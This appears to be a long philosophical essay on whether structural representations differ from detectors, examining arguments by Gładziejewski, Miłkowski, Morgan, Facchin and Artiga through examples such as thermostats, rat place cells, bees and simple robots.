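The system has one state for each place, which becomes active when the system is there. While it plans, these states activate one another in sequence, and the delay between one state and the next equals the distance between their places. A comparing component adds up the delays along each route and selects the route with the smaller total. The table gives the results of three interventions, each made on the original system.

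| Intervention | Total delay for A-B-D | Total delay for A-C-D | Route chosen | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 7 | A-B-D | 4 |
| Triple every delay | 12 | 21 | A-B-D | 4 |
| Raise the total for A-B-D to 8 | 8 | 7 | A-C-D | 7 |
| Double the firing rates but keep the delays | 4 | 7 | A-B-D | 4 |

Tripling every delay leaves the choice intact because 12 is still less than 21. The system relies on a longer route having a longer total delay, which tripling preserves, and not on one unit of delay standing for one unit of distance. Which correspondence a system exploits depends on what it is trying to do, so tripling might change the result in another task. Suppose the system also had to decide whether it had enough energy for the journey, and it stayed at home whenever the smallest total was above 10. After the tripling, it would go hungry although the food was only 4 units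 away.

Changing both delays on A-B-D from 2 to 4 raises its total to 8, so the system takes the longer route and travels 3 units further than it needs to. Each state still becomes active at its own place, so the system can recognise D when it arrives. Only the relation among the states is wrong, and the longer trip that results is an example of success dependence. The component that compares the totals provides the relation-sensitivity.

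Changing the firing rates doesn't affect the system's choice of route as long as the delays stay the same. The rates might happen to match something in the world, as they would if the state for B fired faster than the state for C because B is sunnier, but the system wouldn't be using that correspondence to choose a route. The result also shows that the system didn't go wrong in the previous case merely because somebody had interfered with its states.

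Some changes to the delays are harmless too. Raising the total for A-B-D from 4 to 6 makes the match worse, but 6 is still less than 7. Raising the total for A-C-D from 7 to 20 makes the match much worse, but the system still takes the best route. If there were a third route with a length and total delay of 5, raising A-B-D to 6 would make the system take that route instead of the shorter A-B-D. As Lee and Calder put it, a correspondence needs to be only as strong as the task requires. Performance therefore doesn't have to decline in proportion to the distortion, which is the pattern Gładziejewski and Miłkowski expect for the rat, although it might do so on average across many journeys in a complicated maze.

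### Does similarity cause success?

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski think that the similarity between a vehicle and its target can cause a system to succeed. They rely on James Woodward's account of causation, according to which X causes Y if, in some background circumstances, an intervention on X alone would change Y. For structural representations, X is how similar the vehicle is to the target, and Y is how well the system performs. If making the vehicle more similar to the target improves performance, and making it less similar worsens performance, then similarity is a cause of success.

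Greater similarity between a representation and what it represents helps a system only up to a point, beyond which it may make the system less successful. A map that showed every pebble would take too long to use. Similarly, an internal model that reproduced every chance detail of past experience would predict the future badly.

Changing the map in a rat's brain is enough to change how the rat behaves in a maze. One objection is therefore that the vehicle, here the map, causes the behavior by itself, so the explanation doesn't seem to need the map's relation to the maze. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that the map alone explains what the rat does but not whether it succeeds, because the same change to the map could help a rat in one maze and hinder it in another.

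The route-chooser illustrates their reply. Suppose a fallen tree forces a detour between B and D, making A-B-D 8 units long. The original system still takes that route and travels 8 units, while the system whose delays we raised takes A-C-D and travels 7. Raising the delays made the trip 3 units longer before the tree fell, but makes it 1 unit shorter afterwards. We can't tell whether a change to the delays will help or harm the system without knowing the distances.

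This is a convincing answer to anyone who thinks that the vehicle alone explains success, but less so to someone who cites both the vehicle and the target. If we know all the delays and distances, we can work out which route the system will take and how far it will travel without treating similarity as a further cause. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski accept that we can change the similarity only by changing the vehicle or the target. This is hard to reconcile with Woodward's definition, which requires an intervention that changes one variable and no other.

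Similarity makes the explanation more general. When the distances are 4 and 7, the system does equally well with delays of 4 and 7, 12 and 21, or 4 and 20. In each case, the shorter route has the smaller total delay. Someone who knows this can predict which other delays would work and see why they would stop working after the tree fell. A list of individual delays and distances would leave out this pattern. That is a good reason to include the correspondence in an explanation of the system's success, whether or not we call it a cause.

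The relevant correspondence is narrower than overall similarity, though. Delays of 4 and 20 match the distances much less closely than delays of 4 and 7, but they work just as well. The claim that greater similarity leads to greater success is plausible only if we measure similarity by the features that matter for the task.

The argument also applies to detectors. If we made the ultrasound cell in crickets' ears sometimes stay off when a bat was near, bats would presumably catch more crickets. The covariation between the cell and the ultrasound is therefore causally relevant to the crickets' success by the same standard. Nirshberg and Shapiro (2021) argue that structural representations face the same problems that their supporters raise for indicators. Showing that a match contributes to success isn't enough to answer their argument, because indicators also contribute to success.

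### Five definitions of increasing strictness

Artiga thinks that people who disagree about structural representations often have different kinds of use in mind. He sets out five definitions, each of which requires a structural correspondence between the vehicles and the things in the target domain. They differ in what else they require:

1. The correspondence helps to explain how the system uses the individual vehicles to perform a task.
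2. The correspondence helps to explain how the system uses the vehicles and the relation between them to perform a task.
3. Some component of the system also responds to that relation, and this is part of the explanation.
4. The use is also rich, which means that the system performs different mathematical operations on the vehicles.
5. The system can also use the vehicles offline, while current input from the target is not driving them.

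The cricket's ultrasound cell meets the weakest definition. One of its states occurs when there is ultrasound and the other when there is none, and the cricket escapes from bats because each state occurs at the right time. Artiga allows that this correspondence helps to explain the escape in a broad sense. The definition includes ordinary detectors, though it excludes correspondences that do nothing for a system, like the one between the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade and the towns of India.

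If the system must use the relation between the vehicles, the cricket's cell doesn't qualify. Artiga imagines injecting the cricket with a substance that raises the ratio between the cell's two firing rates from 50 to 100, while each rate still corresponds to its own condition. The cricket should escape just as often, which would confirm that it doesn't use the ratio.

Artiga extends this reasoning to a light-sensitive cell whose firing rate varies with brightness. We could list each rate with the brightness that produces it and its effect on later processing. The list would explain how the system works without mentioning any relation between the rates. This argument has the same weakness as the thermostat example. If we changed the rates at will, we would usually also have to change how later cells respond to them.

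Artiga gives associative learning in bees as an example of a mechanism that meets the second definition. A bee that repeatedly encounters an odour together with sugar learns to extend its proboscis, a tongue-like organ, when it smells the odour. Bees learn to connect sugar with colours and odours more easily than with other stimuli. Artiga suggests this is because the purpose of the learning is to pick up causal connections, and some connections are more likely to be causal than others. The learned connection between the bee's state for yellow and its state for sugar corresponds to a connection between yellow flowers and nectar.

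To apply the intervention test, Artiga imagines a child who paints all the flowers in a garden pink. Bees from a nearby nest learn to associate pink with nectar, while bees near a field of sunflowers learn to associate yellow with nectar. Both groups may do well for a while, but when the paint disappears, the first group can no longer find food reliably. The second group does better because the association it learned matches a more durable connection in the world. Artiga concedes that this connection might be a strong correlation rather than a causal link. In either case, the bees' success depends on a relation between their states matching a relation outside them.

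The third definition adds relation-sensitivity, which probably excludes the bees. The state for yellow leads to the state for sugar because the two are connected, but nothing else in the bee needs to respond to the strength of that connection. Similarly, a doorbell rings because a wire connects it to the button, but no part of the doorbell measures the wire. Associative learning is therefore a case of success dependence without relation-sensitivity. To meet the third definition, the bee would need a further mechanism whose response varied with the connection's strength.

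Artiga's example of such a mechanism comes from the binding problem, which is how the brain tracks which features belong to the same object. When we see a yellow circle and a green square, different parts of the brain process colour and shape, yet we don't confuse the scene with a green circle and a yellow square. According to one hypothesis, neurons for features of the same object fire in synchrony. The neurons for "yellow" and "round" would fire together, and so would those for "green" and "square". Synchrony between two neurons would then correspond to their features belonging to the same object.

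Artiga cites a 1996 experiment in which Kreiter and Singer recorded from two cells in the visual system of an awake macaque. The cells fired in synchrony when a single bar crossed the parts of the scene they responded to, but not when two bars did. This supports the correspondence between synchrony and the way features go together, but doesn't show that the brain uses it. For the brain to use it, some component has to respond to synchrony, and researchers have proposed that some neurons act as coincidence detectors, which respond when signals arrive together. Artiga accepts that the role of these rhythms in the brain is still speculative. If the hypothesis is correct, binding meets both conditions for exploitation, because a component responds to synchrony and the animal would confuse objects if the correspondence failed.

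The fourth definition excludes binding by synchrony because synchrony always means the same thing, that two features belong to one object. The idea of rich use comes from Randy Gallistel, who contrasts it with, for example, the use of numbers on football shirts. We can use shirt numbers to tell whether the player who scored is the player who committed a foul, but there is no point in adding two of them. A system makes richer use of its vehicles if it can add, subtract or average them and get a meaningful result.

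Artiga's example is an insect that uses a stored snapshot to find its way back to food. When the insect finds food near a landmark, it stores an image of the surroundings from there. Later it compares this snapshot with what it currently sees and moves in whichever direction reduces the difference. The snapshot stands for the place where the food was, the current image stands for where the insect is now, and the difference between the images stands for the distance between the two places. Researchers disagree about how insects calculate the difference. In one model, they average the directions of the landmarks in each image and subtract one average from the other. Another model uses contrasts in brightness within small patches of the images.

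Snapshot matching is a clear case of relation-sensitivity, because the insect's movements depend on a comparison between two of its own states. It also passes the intervention test, because the insect would have trouble getting back to the food if the difference between the images stopped matching the distance to it. But the insect may not need the difference to stand for an exact distance, since it can reach the food if the difference shrinks as it gets closer.

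Richness probably doesn't make a mechanism more of a structural representation. Shea's adding circuit performs arithmetic on its vehicles, but the relation between its two inputs doesn't represent anything. Binding by synchrony may involve only one simple operation, but that operation depends entirely on a relation between vehicles. Richness measures how much a system can compute with its states, while the third definition comes closest to capturing whether the system exploits the relations among them.

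The fifth definition excludes snapshot matching as Artiga describes it, because the insect has to compare its stored image with the scene in front of it. His example of a mechanism that meets all the conditions is the rat's place cells, which can fire in the order of a route before the rat sets off. Artiga doubts that the correspondence is what makes such a mechanism a clear case of representation, since the offline use alone might explain this.

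## Whether structural representations are only detectors

Each place cell in a rat's hippocampus is both a detector and part of a map. It fires reliably when the rat is in a certain place, and Morgan mentions such cells alongside edge detectors and face detectors. According to the covariation objection, every detector is already a structural representation. If a state changes with some condition in the world, its possible values fall into the same order as the possible conditions, so a system that relies on the state relies on something that shares its target's structure. On this view, a thermostat and a map are the same kind of thing, and the map just has more detail.

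### From covariation to correspondence

Facchin analyzes the thermostat's metal strip, which we can treat as simply growing longer in the heat. Suppose it is 100 mm long at 15 °C, 101 mm at 20 °C and 102 mm at 25 °C. A real strip changes less than this.

1. Pair each length with the temperature at which the strip has that length. The three lengths and three temperatures then match up one to one.
2. Order the lengths by the relation "longer than", which gives 102, 101, 100 mm.
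3. Order the temperatures by the relation "hotter than", which gives 25, 20, 15 °C.
4. Compare the two orders. One length is longer than another exactly when the first goes with a hotter temperature than the second.

That satisfies the formal definition of structural correspondence, with "longer than" as V and "hotter than" as H. Thermostats work because metal expands in the heat, so nobody had to invent a relation to get this result. Facchin finds the same pattern in a hygrometer whose hair lengthens in damp air, a fuel gauge whose float sinks as the tank empties, and a proximity sensor whose signal returns sooner from nearer objects.

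Morgan reaches this conclusion from the theory of measurement, which holds that an instrument can measure something only if there is a homomorphism from what is measured to the instrument's states. The tree's shadow in Ramsey's example can serve as a sundial because its length varies with the height of the sun. The fruit fly's temperature-sensitive neurons likewise share the structure of the temperatures they respond to. According to Morgan, anyone who denies this would also have to deny that thermometers measure temperature.

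Morgan thinks that detectors that seem to have only two states make little difference to the argument. A car's oil light is as much a measuring instrument as its fuel gauge, although it distinguishes fewer conditions. Morgan also doubts that the brain's feature detectors are really on-off devices. In 1988 Lehky and Sejnowski trained a neural network to work out objects' shapes from their shading. Some of its units came to respond much like the "edge" and "line" detectors of the visual cortex, but their role in the network suggested they were extracting information about curvature.

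*Structural and indicator representations* (Nirshberg and Shapiro, 2020) uses a series of springs to connect the two kinds of detector. The first spring stretches by a centimetre for every whole gram hung from it and stays the same length in between. The second stretches by a centimetre for every two grams, and later springs need four, eight and sixteen. The last spring stretches only when the weight reaches 100 kg, so it works like a switch. Each spring responds to weight more coarsely than the one before, but its length still corresponds to weight. Nirshberg and Shapiro conclude that detectors are a limiting case of structural representations and differ from them only in degree.

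The series does show that correspondence can become very coarse without vanishing. But at the switch, the correspondence adds no information beyond the pairing itself. Three lengths can be paired with three temperatures in six ways, and only two of these put the lengths in rising or falling order. With two states and two conditions, every one-to-one pairing is in rising or falling order, so the on-off detector is bound to have this structure.

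The difference between detectors and structural representations could matter even if there is no sharp boundary between them, just as some people are bald although no exact number of hairs makes them so. Morgan accepts that some correspondences are much richer than others, but thinks richness affects how much a system can represent, not whether it represents at all.

### Promoting detectors or demoting maps

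Detectors and structural representations could share a structure without sharing a function, so Morgan's second step is to compare Dretske's theory of detectors with Gallistel's theory of structural representation, which Morgan considers the best available. Both theories require a state to respond to its target and to help guide behaviour towards it. Gallistel also requires a homomorphism between the state and the target, but if covariation always involves a homomorphism, the two theories pick out the same things.

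Morgan illustrates this with circadian clocks, biochemical mechanisms that run on a cycle of roughly 24 hours and use daylight to stay synchronized with the sun. Gallistel and Dretske both count them as representations. A Somalian cavefish that has evolved in darkness for millions of years has a clock with a 47-hour period that doesn't respond to day and night, so it meets neither Gallistel's conditions for representation nor Dretske's. Morgan concludes that "receptors just are structural representations."

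The equivalence depends on how one states Gallistel's theory. Morgan also quotes a 1990 passage in which Gallistel requires that the brain's stand-ins for things in the world be combined in processes that yield valid inferences. This requirement is not among the three conditions, and a thermostat would have trouble meeting it, since it never combines one state of its strip with another.

Even if detectors and structural representations are the same, detectors may not represent anything. Artiga points out that three claims are in tension: structural representations are clear cases of representation, detectors are not, and detectors are structural representations. Someone who accepts the last claim has to give up one of the others, and the critics disagree about which.

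Morgan is willing to count detectors as representations, in the sense that they guide behaviour by matching the world, but denies that this is distinctively mental. Plants also have circadian clocks, and Ramsey told Morgan in correspondence that these might count as structural representations. Morgan therefore thinks that explaining memory and imagination will require a richer notion of representation.

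Nirshberg and Shapiro argue only that structural representations and detectors either both count as representations or neither does. If we glued a thermostat's strip to something that kept its shape in the heat, the strip would still control the furnace, but at the wrong temperatures. If we stimulated the frog's bug detector directly, the frog would snap at nothing. In both cases, the state can produce behaviour without matching the world, but the behaviour won't reliably succeed. They think anyone who already accepts structural representations shouldn't be surprised if detectors qualify too.

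Facchin instead argues that structural representations fail Ramsey's job description challenge. He assumes that detectors fail it, and uses simple robots and a modified smoke detector to argue that detectors can satisfy all four of Gładziejewski's conditions. He doesn't think a system's states count as representations just because the system does better when they match their targets. A gun fires more erratically when its firing pin follows the trigger less closely, but this doesn't make the pin a representation of the trigger.

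The choice between promotion and demotion depends on what one already thinks about detectors. Someone who finds it obvious that the fly's neurons represent heat will promote, while someone more persuaded by the comparison with a firing pin will demote. One can also defend the distinction between structural representations and detectors without demoting detectors. Miłkowski defended it jointly with Gładziejewski, but in *Madness Rather Than Method* he argues that Gładziejewski should not claim that only structural representations are genuine.

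### Is the ordering idle?

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski accept that a thermostat's strip has the same structure as the temperatures but deny that this structure contributes to how the thermostat works. To adapt their scrambled strip, described earlier, suppose the strip is 101 mm long at 15 °C, 102 mm at 20 °C and 100 mm at 25 °C. "Longer than" no longer matches "hotter than", because the strip is shortest when the room is hottest. The thermostat can still keep the room comfortable if each length puts the furnace into the right state for its temperature. The thermostat could therefore have worked without the original ordering. This argument works only if we may also rebuild the switch, but even an ordinary switch reacts to one length at a time.

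Nirshberg and Shapiro reply that Gładziejewski and Miłkowski overlook how exploitation helps determine which structural resemblances exist. One way to develop this reply is to order the scrambled lengths by how much heating each triggers. That order again matches the order of the temperatures, so scrambling the strip would only replace one correspondence with another.

This reply relies on a relation that consists only in how the furnace reacts to each length, which is the kind Shea excludes. If such relations counted, any device that reacted suitably to each of its states would exploit a structural correspondence, so saying that detectors exploit one would mean only that they work.

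### The argument from timing

Facchin argues from the timing of a detector's states rather than from length, because he is looking for a structural similarity that no detector could do without. Suppose a room is at 15 °C at noon, 20 °C at one o'clock and 25 °C at two. A working strip has its 15-degree shape at noon, its 20-degree shape at one and its 25-degree shape at two, whatever those shapes are. One shape then occurs an hour before another exactly when its temperature occurs an hour before the other's. If the strip took its 25-degree shape at one and its 20-degree shape at two, this match would break down, and the thermostat would respond as if the room were too hot and then too cool. Rebuilding the switch can make up for scrambled lengths, but not for scrambled times. Facchin concludes that every system that relies on a detector exploits at least this similarity.

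Facchin also argues that nothing could be a detector without it. In one of Dretske's definitions, a state indicates a condition if the condition is more probable when the state occurs than in general. For example, a room might be at 20 °C a tenth of the time overall, but nine tenths of the time when the strip has its 20-degree shape. Suppose that a detector and its target have no relations in common, not even temporal ones. When the detector returns to an earlier state, the target can't also have returned to the state it was in then, because both would have repeated after the same interval, which would be a shared relation. Facchin infers that the target could be in any state when the detector is in a given state. Every condition would then be exactly as probable given the detector's state as it is in general, so the detector's state wouldn't indicate anything.

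This inference isn't quite right. If the target could never be in its original state when the detector returned to its own, the detector's state would still carry information, because it would rule that condition out. The argument also relies on a very weak kind of similarity. Two coins tossed once a minute will sometimes both land heads twice in a row, although neither indicates anything about the other. Facchin concedes that one shared repetition would be a very thin similarity, but says that the definition he is criticising requires only that some relations match. His conclusion has a simpler basis. If a detector's states reliably occur along with certain conditions, they will also tend to occur in the same order and at the same intervals as those conditions.

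A reviewer raised the case of litmus paper, which changes colour according to the acidity of a liquid. Suppose we dip the litmus paper, take it out and dilute the liquid. The acidity changes but the colour stays the same, so the timing no longer matches. Facchin answers that the litmus paper misindicates the acidity until we dip it again. He adds that similarity comes in degrees, and that maps don't match their territories perfectly either.

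The reviewer also asked whether the argument makes the vervets' alarm calls a structural representation. Facchin agrees that a collection of detectors need not mirror the collection of their targets, just as we can put a map of Sydney north of a map of Rome without misrepresenting where the cities are. But the calls have to occur in the same order as the predators appear, or some monkeys will die, so he thinks the group is sensitive to the temporal relations among the calls.

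We can test this claim by imagining a strip that reacts exactly an hour late. If the room is at 15 °C at noon, 20 °C at one o'clock and 25 °C at two, the strip takes the corresponding shapes at one, two and three. The shapes occur in the same order and at the same intervals as the temperatures. But at one o'clock the strip has its 15-degree shape, so a thermostat set to 18 °C would turn on the furnace even though the room is already at 20 °C. The thermostat works only if each shape occurs at the same time as its temperature. That is a relation between a vehicle and its target, whereas structural correspondence concerns relations among vehicles.

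If each shape occurs at the same time as its temperature, the shapes must occur in the right order. So we can't disturb the order while leaving each shape matched to its temperature, as the intervention test would require. When Facchin's strip wrongly takes its 25-degree shape at one o'clock, that shape is enough to explain the error. We don't need to mention the strip's shape at noon or at two.

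A device that did respond to timing would go wrong under different conditions. A fire alarm, for example, could store the temperature reading from a minute ago, compare it with the current reading, and sound if the temperature had risen by more than eight degrees. It would work just as well if its thermometer always read five degrees too high, because the differences between readings would be the same. If its readings all arrived ten seconds late, it would sound ten seconds late but for the same rises in temperature. It would go wrong if the interval between the two readings grew from one minute to ten, because ordinary warming could then set it off. The thermostat, by contrast, goes wrong if its strip is always five degrees out, and it doesn't compare readings from different times, so it has no such interval.

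The vervets are like the thermostat in this respect. A monkey that hears the eagle call looks up, whichever predator the previous call was for. The group depends on monkeys giving each call when its predator appears, but in the example as described, no monkey uses the order of the calls.

Facchin expects opponents to say that only timeless similarities should count, and he rightly calls this ad hoc. The fire alarm shows that a system can exploit temporal relations. He also considers the suggestion that detectors succeed because they indicate their targets, not because they structurally resemble them. He answers that indication is itself a kind of structural similarity. But the late strip keeps the similarity in timing and is still a poor guide to the present temperature, so this kind of similarity alone does not give the thermostat the information it needs.

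### Two meanings of use

Artiga thinks the two sides are probably arguing about different kinds of use. On the weakest of his five definitions, a correspondence only has to help explain how a system uses its individual vehicles. He thinks Morgan, Nirshberg, Shapiro and Facchin are probably right that detectors typically meet this definition, because each of a detector's states has to occur in the right circumstances, and a correspondence holds when they do. Those who distinguish structural representations from detectors usually mean a stronger kind of use, in which the system also benefits from the relations among its vehicles.

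Whether a graded photoreceptor provides a structural representation depends on the definition. On the weakest definition, a cell whose signal grows stronger as the light gets brighter provides a structural representation of brightness. Artiga denies that it does so on the second, which requires the system to use the relation between vehicles. The doubt about the scrambled strip applies here too, because later cells that we left unchanged would still rely on the order of the signals. The circuit more clearly fails the third definition, because nothing in it responds to the relation between one signal and another.

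Suppose we add a cell that receives signals from two photoreceptors aimed at neighbouring points and responds more strongly the more the signals differ. If the animal uses this response to find the edges of objects, a relation between two signals helps it deal with a relation between two brightnesses. The difference between the signals is useful because it tracks the contrast between the two points, unlike the difference between the angles of the two eyes, which is useful because it tracks an object's distance. The circuit therefore meets the third definition, although neither photoreceptor has changed.

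Cells can therefore be detectors and also form part of a structural representation. Each of the two photoreceptors detects the brightness at one point, and together they can also serve as a structural representation if something compares their signals. Likewise, each place cell is a detector because it responds to its own place, and the rat exploits a structural correspondence if it also uses the relations among many such cells to choose a route.

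### What Facchin withdrew

Facchin later came to a similar diagnosis and included himself in it. In *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics* (2024), he distinguishes four things that philosophers have called structural representations:

- A structural map is a single vehicle whose parts stand in the same pattern of relations as the parts of its target. This is the conception he associates with Gładziejewski's four conditions.
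- A structural simulation is a computational process whose steps mirror changes in its target, such as a program that subtracts each sale from a shop's stock.
- A structural space is the range of states available to a graded detector, which has the same order as the range of conditions it detects.
- Structural dynamics is the match in timing between a detector's states and the conditions they indicate.

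In 2021 Facchin argued that some detectors meet all the conditions for being structural maps. He now writes that he "was wrong", because no individual state of a detector has the structure of its target. When the thermostat's strip is 101 mm long, it doesn't have parts arranged like the different temperatures. Only the whole range of its lengths, or their sequence over time, has a structure that matches anything about the temperature.

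He still holds that all detectors have the match in timing and that graded detectors also have a matching range of states, so detectors remain structural representations in two of the four senses. He also still does not accept that the brain contains structural representations of the kind Ramsey wanted. He describes himself as an anti-representationalist, and he says in a footnote that structural representations do not meet the job description challenge, although he has given up an argument for that conclusion.

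Facchin also reconstructs the history of the debate, and if he is right, the participants changed the subject at least twice without noticing. On his account, Ramsey said that structural simulations are not detectors, and Morgan replied with a point about structural spaces, or perhaps structural dynamics. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski then disputed whether some of these spaces were structural representations, and Facchin answered them with an argument about dynamics that he presented as an argument about maps.

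His correction depends on whether the structure lies inside one vehicle or among several, which is a poor place to draw the line. Maley treats thermometers and maps as simpler and more complex cases of the same kind of representation. The rat's map consists of relations among many cells, so it counts as a structural map only if we treat the whole population as one vehicle. But we could equally treat the successive lengths of the thermostat's strip as one vehicle spread out over time. It matters more whether the system can use the relations to guide what it does. The connections between place cells let one cell's activity influence another's, whereas nothing in the thermostat retains the strip's earlier lengths.

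### What survives of the objection

The objection defeats any account that distinguishes maps from detectors only by saying that maps share the structure of their target. If a neuron's firing rate rises steadily with the size of an object, the rates match the sizes, but we should expect that of an ordinary detector. The match gives us no reason to think that the brain compares one rate with another. Adding that the animal does better when the match is good doesn't save the account, since this is also true of detectors.

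Relation-sensitivity separates the thermostat from the rat's map, but it doesn't separate simple devices from sophisticated ones. A detector with a thousand states might have no component that compares any two of them, while the fire alarm needs only one stored reading and a way to subtract it from another. The alarm responds to a relation between its states, and it succeeds because this relation matches a relation between temperatures. So even if some detectors are not structural representations, Morgan's claim that structural representations are not distinctively mental still stands.

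Artiga raises a further difficulty for the view that exploiting a correspondence makes something a clear case of representation. The rat's map and the cricket's ultrasound cell both rely on a correspondence in the broad sense, but only the map is a clear case. Presumably, the map is clearer because of something the cell lacks. Artiga suggests features such as relation-sensitivity and offline use, but he grants that this is an inference to the best explanation and could be mistaken.

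Defenders can reply that relation-sensitivity is useful only alongside correspondence. Responding to the delays between place cells would be useless to a rat if those delays had nothing to do with distances, so sensitivity alone can't explain the rat's success. This is a fair answer to the cricket example, but not to the fire alarm, which has both correspondence and sensitivity and still seems a much less obvious case of representation than the rat's map. One important difference is that the alarm can only compare temperatures it has already registered, while the rat can activate the cells for a route before it has taken a step.

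## Absent targets and detected errors

Gładziejewski uses the example of a key to explain why structural similarity and action guidance may not be enough for representation. A key opens a lock because its teeth match the inside of the lock, and a key that matches badly won't turn. The key's structure corresponds to the lock and helps somebody act on it, but we wouldn't say that it represents the lock. He added the conditions of separability and error detection to exclude such cases.

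### Acting on what isn't there

A vehicle is weakly separable from its target if it can guide action while the target has no causal connection with the vehicle or with the component that uses it. Gładziejewski thinks the toy car with the S-shaped groove meets this condition, because the road acts on neither the groove nor the steering wheel. But the car as a whole is in contact with the road throughout. A vehicle is strongly separable if it can guide action while the target has no causal connection with the system as a whole. To illustrate, Gładziejewski imagines a car that carries a miniature track and a miniature copy of itself. Before setting off, the car tries different grooves in the miniature and then uses the one that worked best.

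Whether a vehicle is strongly separable depends on what we count as its target. A rat planning a route at the entrance to a maze is in contact with the maze, but it may have no contact with the food at the far end. Offline use requires less than strong separability, because the rat can be touching the maze as long as current input from the maze isn't driving the vehicle.

In the early 1990s, some philosophers pointed to simple robots that navigated by reacting directly to their surroundings, and concluded that cognition in general might not need representations. Clark and Toribio replied in *Doing without representing?* (1994) that these robots always had a suitable signal to react to. They called a task representation-hungry if its target sends no usable signal, or if the signals are too varied and irregular for a system to rely on directly. In an example of the first kind, macaques avoid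 fights with monkeys they have seen grooming a high-ranking female, because she is likely to support her groomer. They keep avoiding these fights long after the grooming has stopped, so something inside them apparently makes up for the missing signal. Facchin's *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge* illustrates the second kind with the pope's belongings. The pope's ring looks nothing like his robes, and neither gives off a signal that marks it as his.

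Some readers take this as an argument that thinking about absent things must involve representations. Facchin points out that Clark and Toribio claimed only that nobody had yet explained such thinking without them. He also disputes their assumption that the environment doesn't supply the information these tasks need. For instance, a letter that somebody leaves by the front door can prompt them to post it the next day, even if they have forgotten about it. It is harder to see what in a macaque's surroundings could replace the memory of grooming that ended an hour ago.

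But the macaque's memory doesn't have to resemble a map, since a lasting reluctance to fight one particular monkey would be enough. The absence of a target is a reason to look for something inside the animal that stands in for it, but the structure of that stand-in may not matter.

### Finding out that a map is wrong

An error is system-detectable if something inside the system can register it, without an outside observer who compares the representation with the world. Gładziejewski takes the requirement that errors be system-detectable from Mark Bickhard, who argues that no organism can check from outside itself whether its inner states match the world. But an organism can register that an action has failed, which is a sign that any representation the action relied on was wrong. Bickhard also thinks that organisms couldn't learn representations without detecting errors.

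Gładziejewski describes two ways to build error detection into the car with the miniature. Sensors on its sides could register when the car hits the edge of the track, and after a certain number of hits it would stop and choose another groove. Alternatively, the miniature car could record its distance from the edges of the miniature track, and the real car could compare these distances with its own as it drove. A large difference would suggest that the groove was wrong. A simple detector is enough in both cases. The car doesn't have to represent the fact that it has made an error, so the account doesn't presuppose what it is trying to explain.

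A failed action doesn't always mean that the representation is wrong, though. A hiker with an accurate map can still get lost by misreading it, and Facchin notes that a system that registers only failed actions can't distinguish a misreading from an error in the map. Some errors also cause no failure, so a system that relied on failure to find its errors would miss them. Facchin cites research on optimism, which suggests that people sometimes do better because they overestimate their prospects.

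Jonny Lee suggested in 2018 that an account of structural representation could do without error detection. The map that still shows a collapsed bridge supports this suggestion, because it is wrong about the town even if its owner never learns of the collapse. Facchin doesn't rule the condition out, but he thinks nobody has justified it except as a way to exclude counterexamples. Bickhard wants a representation to be a representation for the organism that uses it. Facchin replies that cognitive scientists accept many representations that don't meet this standard, such as the syntactic trees in theories of language. Lee and Calder keep the error-detection condition and combine it with the ability to correct the vehicle afterwards.

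### Detectors in robots

Facchin argues that detectors can meet both of these extra conditions, using real robots as examples. The DidaBots push cubes into clusters. Each robot has four proximity sensors on its sides, none at the front, and a motor for each side. When a sensor responds to a cube, it speeds up the wheels on its own side and slows down those on the other, so the robot turns away. If the robot runs into a cube head-on, it pushes the cube until a sensor responds to another one. The robot then turns away and leaves the first cube near the second.

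Facchin says that weakly separated detectors control the pushing, because the robot pushes a cube only while none of its sensors is responding to one. But the sensors are also inactive when the robot crosses an empty floor, so their inactivity can't stand in for the cube in front. It correctly indicates that there are no cubes at the sides. Similarly, a doorbell's silence when nobody presses the button doesn't stand in for an absent visitor.

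Inman Harvey and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs through repeated variation and selection, to evolve a network that made a robot follow a moving target by sight. When the robot had no contact with the target, it spun on the spot to look for it. The spinning came from a touch sensor in the network whose output became part of its own input at the next moment. This loop turned the network's noise into enough activity to move the robot without any outside signal.

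The robot does start a search by itself for a target it has no contact with. But nothing in Facchin's description suggests that the sensor's activity depends on where the target has gone, so the robot could make the same search whether the target had moved left or right. By contrast, a robot that stored the target's last position and speed, and turned to where the target should be by now, would be using a correspondence offline. Gładziejewski requires a vehicle to perform its usual function while separate from its target, and in his account that function depends on the correspondence. The tracking robot is separate from its target, but it doesn't seem to have anything that represents the target during the search.

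Bovet's robot is more complicated. It has a separate network for each sense and for movement, and each network contains three groups of units. The first registers the current state of that sense or movement. The second receives signals from the other networks and takes on the state that would fit them. For example, when the robot moves forward, the second group in the visual network takes on the state for an expanding scene. The third responds to the difference between the first two and sends it to the rest of the system. The motors run only when at least one network is sending out a difference.

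In one experiment, the robot learned to find a reward at the end of one arm of a T-shaped maze. A touch on one side indicated which way to turn, and the robot learned to rely on this cue instead of a misleading connection between vision and movement. Facchin argues that the robot's detectors meet all four of Gładziejewski's conditions. The robot has no contact with the reward at the start, it explores because of a built-in mismatch in the network for its battery level, and some of its units respond to error.

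However, different parts of the robot meet these conditions, and for different targets. The battery network responds to the robot's own battery, with which it is in constant contact, not to the distant reward. The mismatch that starts the robot moving isn't really an error, just as hunger isn't a mistaken belief that one has eaten. Mismatches in the visual network are more like failed predictions. The learned connection between touch and movement is the best candidate for a representation of the reward's location, because it matches the relation between the cue and the location. But it is a connection between detectors, like the bee's association between yellow and sugar, and not itself a detector.

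### A smoke detector with a memory

Facchin's imaginary smoke detector is a better counterexample, because he can argue that one component meets every condition in relation to one target. In an ordinary optical detector, smoke enters a chamber and deflects a beam of light onto a sensor, which closes a switch and powers an alarm. Suppose fires in a certain building also produce heavy toxic fumes, which stay near the floor after the fire is out. The fumes don't reach the detector on the ceiling, but the alarm should keep ringing until the ventilation has removed them.

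To do this, Facchin places a capacitor, a component that stores electrical energy, between the switch and the alarm. The capacitor charges while the fire burns and powers the alarm afterwards. A longer fire leaves more charge in the capacitor and more fumes on the floor, so the charge indicates the amount of fumes even though neither affects the other. Suppose each minute of fire produces fumes that take two minutes to clear and stores enough charge for two minutes of ringing. After a ten-minute fire, the fumes and the ringing both last 20 minutes. If somebody installed a weaker fan that needed 30 minutes to clear the same fumes, the alarm would stop ten minutes too soon.

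For error detection, Facchin adds a second switch after the capacitor and a timer that starts when the light sensor responds. When the timer runs out, it opens the second switch and turns off the alarm. But if the air becomes hot, a metal strip expands and stops the timer, so the alarm keeps ringing. If there is no heat, there was probably no fire, and the device has corrected a false alarm. Facchin concludes that the capacitor now meets all four conditions, although it is still only a battery for the alarm.

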